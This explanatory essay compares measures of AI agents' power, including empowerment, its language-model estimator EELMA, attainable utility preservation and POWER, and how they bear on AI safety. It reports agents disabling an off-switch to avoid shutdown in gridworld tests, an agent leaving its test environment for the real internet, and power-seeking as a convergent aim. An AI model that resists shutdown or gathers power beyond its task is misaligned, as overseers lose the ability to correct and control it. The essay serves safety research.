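# Measuring the power of AI agents: counting options or weighting them by value

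## What is being measured when we measure an agent's power?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program that carries out plans. Its power here means its ability to bring about a range of outcomes. This includes outcomes it never chooses to bring about, so a miser with a fortune has the power that money gives even without spending it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to express this ability as a number, or at least to rank situations by how much power the agent has in them. They disagree about the formula, and much of the disagreement is over whether to count worthless or dangerous possibilities.

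Even the informal definitions of power differ a little. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power because it helps with so many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more of it if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Only the first definition involves a notion of better and worse, because it refers to goals.

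On either definition, power differs from getting what one wants. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) point out in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* that the slave of a benevolent master may live well without any power, and so may a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority. They measure power by a person's menu, the set of outcomes that person can bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A voter who can tip the result has the menu {Yes, No}. If everybody else votes Yes, the menu shrinks to {Yes}, but a voter who wanted Yes is still content with the result.

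The options on a menu are the outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about from its current situation. A lottery ticket and a sure ten pounds are both options. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) adds that the options must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that the person ends up with exactly one of them. A person who may buy insurance or go without has the menu {buy insurance, skip insurance}, but a law requiring insurance would reduce it to {buy insurance}, which has one option and offers no choice.

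Power over other people needs separate treatment. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The measures discussed here mostly concern power-to. The two are connected, since controlling other people's labour is one way to get things done, but a gain in power-to need not leave anyone else worse off. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more as well.

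### States, actions, policies and value

Many formal measures use the same model of a situation, the Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduce it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward). One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, to recharge. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, which is what "Markov" refers to. The model specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

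A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. In this example, the robot gets one point for every can and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "always wait".

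As an invented example, suppose a search on a high battery always brings in three cans and leaves the battery low, waiting brings in one can and leaves the battery unchanged, and recharging brings in none. A search on a low battery always ends in a rescue, after which the battery is high again. Starting from a high battery, the policy of alternately searching and recharging earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on forever. To compare endless streams of rewards, theorists use *discounting*, which means multiplying a reward by a factor γ, a little below one, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, alternately searching and recharging is worth 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.6561 × 3 + …, or about 15.8. Always waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

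Discounting can represent a risk of death as well as impatience. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes a fixed chance, 1 − γ, at every step that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. When γ is 0.9, that chance is one in ten, so the robot lasts ten steps on average. If it collects one can per step, it collects ten cans on average.

No policy does better than 15.8 from a high battery, so 15.8 is the *optimal value* of that state. From a low battery the best course is to recharge first, and the optimal value is 0.9 × 15.8, about 14.2. Both figures depend on the reward function. Suppose the battery, the actions and the office stayed the same, but the robot instead earned one point for every step that began with a full charge. It should then stand still once charged, and the optimal values would be 10 from a high battery and 9 from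 a low one. An optimal value therefore measures how well an agent could do at one goal, and a general measure of its power has to be based on many goals or none.

Turner and colleagues first remove the reward function, leaving only states, actions and the transitions between them. Following a policy from a given state produces a pattern of future states, and the agent's options in that state are the different patterns its policies can produce. In one of their small diagrams, a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which can represent shutdown, has one option. Another state has two, because the agent can stay there or move back and forth between it and a neighbouring state. A third state has three, because the agent could also settle in a neighbouring state. Counting these options doesn't require knowing how valuable the states are.

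### Three uses of a measure

One of three reasons to measure power is to *predict* what an AI agent will seek when nobody knows its goals. Some aims are useful for achieving almost any other aim, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence, and power is the standard candidate for such an aim. Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function (a score for each final outcome) at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. If one situation offers every option another does, plus more, such an agent is more likely to choose the situation with more options. Survival is the clearest example. Destruction leaves an agent with one possible outcome, and if the agent could also have produced that outcome by surviving and doing nothing, survival only adds to its options.

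A second purpose is to limit the power an AI system gains. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, observe that recognising when an AI system is amassing power requires some way to measure power. Designers can also build a measure into the system's training. Existing methods that do this penalise an agent for departing from a baseline. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that two of the best known assess what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective and don't measure what people can do.

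The remaining purpose is to *protect* the power people keep. People can lose control through many small transfers, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that avoiding this means tracking what people can still do. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. The driver's goals never changed, and nothing ever felt like a loss. Heitzig and Potham go further and propose that an AI system's objective should be to promote human power.

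The word "power" therefore refers to both a danger and a good. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, list power-seeking among the central concerns of AI safety and call the ability to pursue diverse goals essential for wellbeing. Oberman doubts that a single formula can measure both the machine's power and people's power. A measure of a person's power should show what that person can still secure, whereas a measure of an AI adviser's power should show how far it could move the world from the course it would otherwise have taken, and so rightly counts the capacity to destroy. We also cannot calculate people's power by subtracting the machine's, because the total amount of power-to is not fixed.

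### The transport example

A small example shows how the formulas disagree. A traveller has to cross a city, and the planner arranging the transport does not know the traveller's tastes. The traveller is equally likely to be one of two types. One type prefers the bus to the bicycle, and the other prefers the bicycle. Both would much rather have a fast train, and neither has any use for a car without brakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the options are worth the following:

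| Option | Worth to the bus type | Worth to the bicycle type |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bicycle | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast train | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car without brakes | 0 | 0 |

The planner can offer any of five menus. The simplest measure of the traveller's power is the number of options on each.

| Menu | Plain count |
|---|---|
| {bus} | 1 |
| {bus, bicycle} | 2 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 3 |
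| {train} | 1 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 3 |

The count includes only the sure outcomes. A traveller could also let a coin decide between bus and bicycle. Since the coin could have any bias, this would add infinitely many options, so a plain count has to leave them out.

Adding either the brakeless car or the train to {bus, bicycle} raises the count from two to three. A planner who wants a higher score could therefore add the car, which is presumably cheaper.

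Option-counting measures of power depend on how many distinct options an agent has, not on how good those options are. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) gave counting a formal basis in economics. They proposed three plausible axioms for ranking menus by the freedom of choice they offer and proved that only counting, which they called the "naive principle", satisfies all three. Empowerment is a more sophisticated option-counting measure, defined as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. When the result of every action is certain, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach.

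A value-weighted measure weights each option by how good it is according to some stated standard. A crude version adds up the options' average values to the two types: 0.5 each for the bus and the bicycle, 0.9 for the train and 0 for the car. The five menus then score 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.9, in the order of the table. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, accounts for value less crudely by averaging how well an agent could do over many possible reward functions.

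The crude sum also shows a possible drawback of weighting. {train} now scores well above {bus}, although a traveller with either menu has no choice. The extra 0.4 reflects a better ride, which probably doesn't give the traveller more power. Oberman requires a measure of power to register how far an agent can change what happens, not its luck in having good things within reach, and a sum of values fails that test. Somebody also has to supply the weights for real people, whereas in the example they come from two types whose tastes the planner knows.

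Some comparisons need no weights. If one menu contains everything on another, it offers at least as much power on any measure that never falls when options are added. Oberman shows that, for situations in a Markov decision process, this is the same as doing at least as well for every possible utility function. So {bus, bicycle, train} ranks at least as high as {train}, and adding the brakeless car to {bus, bicycle} cannot lower the score on any such measure. But this test cannot rank {train} against {bus, bicycle}, or the menu that includes the car against the one that includes the train, because neither menu contains the other. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, each of whom can do things the other cannot. Ranking such cases requires a further principle, and two candidates are counting the options and summing their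 values.

A plain count gives the brakeless car the same credit as the train, which looks like an obvious fault to a commuter. Gustafsson reports a milder case from the economist Amartya Sen, who denied that a second car with a defective gearbox necessarily expands anyone's opportunities. But the values in the table are a commuter's, so weighting options by them may not give the right measure for other agents. An agent that wanted to break through a barrier might have a use for a car that cannot stop, and anyone guarding the barrier would want that car counted.

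## How does empowerment count an agent's options?

Empowerment uses information theory to measure an agent's options, so it can account for an action that works only half the time, which a plain count can't handle well. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* that an agent's actions be treated as a message sent into the world, and the state that follows as the message received. They wanted a single drive that could guide any animal or robot without a separate design for each task. One of their examples is the board game Othello, in which a player with no better plan does well to keep as many moves open as possible. But they point out that counting moves is too crude, because different moves may have the same result and one move may have several possible results.

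### From information to empowerment

The basic quantity in information theory is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

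*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the resulting state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once we know the action. Suppose a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button, and somebody presses each half the time. If the lamp obeys, its state is uncertain by 1 bit before we know which button the person pressed and by nothing afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a broken wire keeps the lamp dark, there was never any uncertainty to remove, and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the lamp flickers at random. The state is then uncertain, but knowing the button doesn't help to predict it.

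Mutual information still depends on the person's habits. Someone who presses "on" nine times in ten transmits only 0.47 bits through a lamp that works perfectly. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any mixture of actions could achieve, which is 1 bit for the working lamp.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to a later state. For an agent that starts in state s and takes n actions,

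empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where Sₙ is the state after the last action and the maximum runs over every probability distribution on sequences of n actions. The agent need not behave according to the best distribution, which serves only to score the situation.

### Squares on a floor

If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of distinct states the agent can reach, and each doubling of N adds one bit.

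Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, work this out for an agent on a square grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. On an open floor, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n moves. The same method can be used to count the cells within reach of an agent in the corner of a large floor or in the middle of a locked three-by-three-cell room, if an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

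| Starting point | 1 move | 2 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Locked room | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

Over one move, the prisoner scores as high as the agent on the open floor and higher than the free agent in the corner. The agent in the corner overtakes the prisoner only at three moves, when it can reach ten cells and the prisoner can still reach only nine.

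Very long horizons cause a different problem. In a maze of a hundred cells, an agent with a hundred moves can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of early work on the measure, call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because the agent is so powerful that the measure gives every situation the same score. Intermediate horizons work better. Klyubin and colleagues found that, over ten moves in such a maze, the cells with the highest empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the other cells. But this correspondence can fail if something beyond the horizon differs from what lies within it.

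Now suppose the open floor is slippery. Each of the five actions has an 80% chance of taking the agent to the intended cell and a 5% chance of taking it to each of the other four. The agent can still reach five cells in one move, but knowing the action still leaves 1.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. Empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.20, about the same as for an agent with perfect control choosing among 2.3 cells. If all five cells were equally likely whatever the agent did, empowerment would be zero.

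This example is easy because the noise affects every action alike, so the best mixture uses them all equally. When noise affects actions differently, researchers usually find the best mixture with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average result.

### The transport menus

A traveller who picks one means of transport takes a single action whose result is certain, so the traveller's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options.

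| Menu | Plain count | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 1 | 0 bits |
| {bus, bicycle} | 2 | 1 bit |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| {train} | 1 | 0 bits |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 3 | 1.58 bits |

The ranking is the same as before, and the brakeless car still counts for as much as the train. But empowerment can handle the coin toss, which a plain count had to leave out. Letting a coin decide between bus and bicycle adds nothing to empowerment, whatever the coin's bias, because a mixture of results the traveller can already achieve is never more distinctive than those results.

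Empowerment counts an unreliable option as part of an option. Suppose the railway cancels half its trains, and a traveller who chose the train then ends up on the bus. The empowerment of the menu {bus, bicycle, train} is now log₂ 2.25, or 1.17 bits, as if the train were a quarter of an option. Empowerment therefore falls if the train is unreliable but not if it is slow, and a car that always crashes counts as a full option.

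Empowerment does reflect what happens after the crash. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, so that a dead agent has no empowerment. A traveller maximising empowerment would then want to have the car as an option but would avoid taking it. Having the car still adds to empowerment over a longer horizon, because being dead in a wrecked car is one more state the traveller could end up in.

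### Acting on what one sees

Klyubin and colleagues' formula is *open-loop*, meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance. A *closed-loop* version lets each action depend on what the agent has seen so far. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) study agency using a small maze where this difference matters. One arm holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock, but the agent does not know which is which. It can enter the left arm, enter the right arm, or visit a cue that points to the cheese. The arms are traps, so once the agent enters one, it keeps seeing the same thing whatever it does next.

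With two moves, an open-loop agent can finish at the cue or in an arm with unknown contents. A closed-loop agent can read the cue and then choose the cheese or the shock, so it has three distinguishable endings instead of two. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. That seems doubtful for AI agents that search the web or inspect a computer before acting, because much of what they can achieve depends on what they learn along the way.

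Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a closed-loop version with *directed information*. At each step, they take the information that the actions so far carry about the next state, given the states already seen, and add up the results. They also score the whole path and not only its endpoint, so their figure is never lower than the open-loop one and can be much higher. An agent on the open floor can trace 3,125 different paths in five moves, which gives 11.6 bits instead of 5.93. In the locked room, the endpoint score never exceeds 3.17 bits, however many moves the agent has, but the path score keeps rising by about two bits a move because it also counts the different ways of pacing back and forth.

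### Could, believes it could, and would

Every version so far requires the probability of each result given each action. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective when it is calculated from the true probabilities and subjective when it is calculated from the agent's beliefs about them. Someone who sits in an unlocked room but believes the door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment. Anyone guarding against an AI system should care about what it could do, but predicting what it will choose has to start from what it believes it could do.

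Wilson and colleagues looked one move ahead in the maze. They gave the agent correct beliefs, so the two agreed. At the start, the left and right arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the three actions count as only two and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Once it has seen the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, and it has 1.58 bits. Inside an arm it has 0 bits, even if it has found the cheese.

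Preferences narrow the range further. Wilson and colleagues borrow Polani's example of a footballer with the ball, who has a great deal of potential influence over where it goes next. But in front of an open goal, a footballer who wants to score has only one thing to do. Wilson and colleagues call the influence that remains once preferences have limited the choice "actual" empowerment. By this standard, an agent that loves cheese has no empowerment anywhere in the maze, since it will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. That looks like a poor measure of power, because it counts an agent as powerless for being decisive.

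Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive the more general result that if an agent's goal and observations fully determine its actions, those actions generate no directed information once the goal is known. The actions carry information only about which goal the agent has. Watching a purposeful agent pursue one goal therefore reveals very little about its power, so estimating its power from behaviour requires observing it pursue many goals.

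### Which differences count?

An empowerment score depends on the horizon and also on how finely we describe the states, which is the individuation problem. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore lists a "resolution convention" among the things one must fix before measuring empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions count as one result if we describe only the page, and as two if we also describe the hands.

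Their solution is to count a difference only if the agent can perceive it with its own sensors. They tested this by adding a box that the agent on the grid can push. An agent that perceives the box scores up to 7.79 bits over five moves, because it can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. An agent that cannot perceive the box scores 5.93 bits everywhere, although it pushes the box just as much.

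Using sensors makes the measure well defined, but it can still give unreasonable scores. Salge and colleagues note that an agent whose sensors recorded all its past actions could tell every sequence of actions apart, and would therefore get the maximum score wherever it was. With continuous quantities, the score can be infinite, because a real number measured without error can hold unlimited information. Rounding the measurements keeps the score finite but can distort it. If we round positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single step can cross a rounding boundary from 1.5 but not from 1.0. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead selects the parts of the state that the agent cares to control and then adds noise to the observations.

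In the transport example, the score depends heavily on how the state is described. If a bus has fifty free seats and the state records where the traveller sits, the menu {bus} scores log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. That is more than three times the score of {bus, bicycle, train} when the state leaves out the seats. Painting half the buses red could also raise the score if the state recorded the colour of the bus.

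Wilson and colleagues ran into this problem with a standard software version of their maze. This version gives the agent's position, its reward and the context separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Every action has distinguishable results, so empowerment starts at its maximum and the cue cannot raise it. They built a simpler maze to avoid this. They also propose measuring empowerment only over the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about.

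Unlike value-weighting, this proposal requires somebody to judge only which differences matter, not which outcomes are better, so a shock still counts for as much as cheese. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They also construct a board of switches that is useless for all of a person's possible goals, yet gives the person more empowerment than an interface that makes every goal attainable. This matters in practice because some researchers have proposed AI assistants that maximise a person's empowerment. A coarser description can remove the dust, the switches and the bus seats, but not the brakeless car, because a crash differs from a bus ride on any description that a traveller would accept.

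### Measuring language-model agents

Most early work on empowerment used grids, pendulums and simple simulated robots. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) extend it to language model agents, which learn about the state from text, such as the contents of a web page, and act by writing text, such as an instruction to move left or click on a link. Their method, EELMA, picks a future moment at random, with nearer moments more likely, and estimates how much the current action reveals about the state at that moment beyond what the current state reveals. The average of this estimate over the states the agent visits is its "effective empowerment".

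Unlike Klyubin and colleagues' measure, this one does not take a maximum over mixtures of actions. It uses the actions the model takes, so a model that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals, although the estimator does not take the goals or rewards as input.

EELMA first converts each text into a list of numbers, and learns to give similar lists to texts that describe similar situations. Otherwise "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states. It then trains neural networks on a matching task called InfoNCE, which involves picking out the observation that really came later from a batch taken mostly from other runs. The networks do this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The estimate of effective empowerment is the average amount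 by which including the action raises the score of the correct observation. This estimate is approximate and sometimes comes out negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games small enough for empowerment to be calculated directly: moving around a grid with boxes in it, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The rank correlation between the estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) On the grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes scored low, an agent with a way out scored higher, and an agent that could push the boxes scored highest. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, direct counting was typically wrong by 0.30 bits on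 the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. In another comparison in the same paper, however, EELMA's average estimate for the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi was much too low, at 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

They then tested whether effective empowerment correlates with success at tasks. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, they compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now old models. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but no simpler measure, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16.

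The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so slow successes count for less. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but GPT-4o had the higher reward because it was quicker. GPT-4o also had the higher empowerment, at 0.71 bits against 0.39. Empowerment would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order if we judged it by success rate alone.

Some high scores clearly didn't reflect competence. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, larger models had higher empowerment on airline tasks, as expected, but smaller models had higher empowerment on retail tasks. The smaller models were inventing invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back was counted as control. Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 41% of its runs it left the test environment for outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and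 colleagues treat this score as artificially inflated, but it may be about right as a measure of power, since an agent that has reached the open internet can affect more than one that has stayed in the test.

The best evidence that EELMA can detect a gain in power comes from an experiment with passwords. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, although logging in earned no reward. A measure of power should score valid details higher, because they give the agent access to pages it could not otherwise change.

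Effective empowerment measures competence as well as power. When Song and colleagues stopped telling the models to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Empowerment in the original sense stayed the same, because the rules and the available moves had not changed. Competence arguably belongs in the measure, since an option is of little use to an agent that cannot work out how to take it. But the measure cannot distinguish a model that is unable to do something from one that merely doesn't do it. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about a capable AI system that behaves predictably until it has a reason not to. Comparing the score with the theoretical maximum would help, but Song and colleagues calculate that maximum only for the small games.

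Their theoretical argument for linking empowerment to reward also makes the strong assumption that rewards are spread uniformly over the states. If every state is equally likely to be the one worth reaching, an agent benefits from having influence over many of them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options are not always better, and give the example of salary negotiations, where one strong job offer can be more useful than several poor ones.

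## How do attainable utility and POWER score a situation?

Empowerment does not use goals. Alternatively, researchers can choose a collection of reward functions, work out how well the agent could do at each from its current situation, and combine the results. The most an agent could get under one reward function is its optimal value, as in the example of the can-collecting robot. Researchers who combine many such values call each one an *attainable utility*. They first used attainable utilities to restrain agents, and later to measure power.

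### A penalty for changing what is attainable

A designer's reward function nearly always leaves something out. A factory robot rewarded only for output may break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward function afterwards won't repair the damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a remedy, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), that doesn't require a list of everything the robot must not break. Side effects such as spilled paint or a broken machine interfere with many goals, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

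The designers supply the main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which it moves these values away from what they would be if the agent did nothing for that step, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

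Reward functions have no natural unit, so the penalty needs a scale. One choice is the total attainable utility when the agent does nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

As an invented example, suppose a robot has to cross a storeroom and a crate stands in its way. There are three auxiliary reward functions, with attainable utilities of 10, 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, its possible next steps cost the following:

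| Action | Attainable utilities | Total change | Deduction from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the crate | 9.9, 6.1, 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Push the crate into a corner for good | 10, 1, 4 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Pick up a master key | 13, 8, 5 | 6 | 0.20 |

The robot will go round the crate unless pushing it earns about 0.16 more reward. Picking up the master key gets the largest penalty, although it breaks nothing. AUP penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would let the robot avoid being switched off without a penalty. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, nearly every attainable utility is about to fall to zero, and avoiding the shutdown raises them all.

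*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that introduced AUP, describes two ways of having a large impact. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up resources that almost every other goal needs. Inventing a powerful, widely applicable algorithm puts an agent in a better position for almost every goal. AUP restrains both, so it limits gaining power as well as doing damage.

However, AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Heitzig and Potham noted the same limitation in existing methods. The blog post discusses using the utilities that humanity can attain, but describes this as too complicated and uses the agent's as a stand-in. The agent's attainable utilities can stay nearly the same when humanity's change. For example, if a robot locks everyone else out of a room and keeps the key it already had, what it can attain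 itself hardly changes.

Turner and colleagues compare acting with doing nothing afresh at each step, because other baselines create odd incentives. If the robot compared the present with its starting state, it would incur a penalty whenever the hands of a clock moved, and would have a reason to stop the clock. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, and it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it would collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without it.

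This makes slow effects hard to detect. Suppose a robot will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The penalty for disabling the switch now is small, because the robot could wait a step and disable it then. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at their discount of 0.996. They address this by imagining that the agent does nothing for several more steps after either choice, and comparing the results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) found that this still misses some delayed effects, and went back to comparing with a world in which the agent had been inactive from the start.

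### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five tiny grid games, each with one side effect to avoid. The agents had twenty steps, and the auxiliary set was thirty random reward functions. They compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent that had no penalty and with an agent that used relative reachability, a method from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that penalises an agent only for making states harder to reach.

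| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Blocking a pallet that is already moving | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Changing AUP one feature at a time showed which features mattered. An agent penalised only for losses in attainable utility disabled the off-switch. An agent whose penalty compared the present with a world in which it had never acted put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five games if it had the same two features as AUP, so the table is better evidence about how to set up the comparison than about the use of random goals. AUP needed only five random goals, which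 Turner and colleagues took as a sign that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

The games also showed that too much caution can stop an agent from reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ended the game, after which every auxiliary utility was zero. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. An agent gains 0.33 by finishing when λ is 0.67, but never finishes when λ is above 1 because the reward would be negative.

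These games had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and said that AUP would need further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score measures how far it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task.

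Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in environments with billions of states. An agent there would need far too much experience to learn the attainable utilities of thirty random reward functions, so they trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward function. On an easy building task, AUP agents caused 28% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. On a more crowded version, they caused 63% and earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing at random, they caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. On a task that involved removing red cells, AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

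A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP on the crowded building task and the removal task. But an agent trained with it usually earned no reward when new cells kept appearing, because the world then changed whatever the agent did. All the agents were tested on the levels they trained on, which makes their results look better than they would on new levels. As in the small games, a large enough λ made the AUP agent stop moving.

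Later work has kept the penalty's form but changed its inputs. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recast the problem as a game in which a person tells an AI system its true objective only after it has started acting. The system therefore does best by staying ready for a range of plausible objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP as one of five strictly ranked objectives. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the penalty to language-model agents by replacing attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers.

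### Averaging over goals

If attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, their average should tell us something about the situation itself. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues draw a reward function R at random from some distribution, take its optimal value V*(s) in state s, and define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the distribution and γ is the discount factor.

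The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The remaining rewards begin one step ahead. A reward of 1 at every future step would be worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. This total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings it back to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent could get in future, on the same scale as those rewards.

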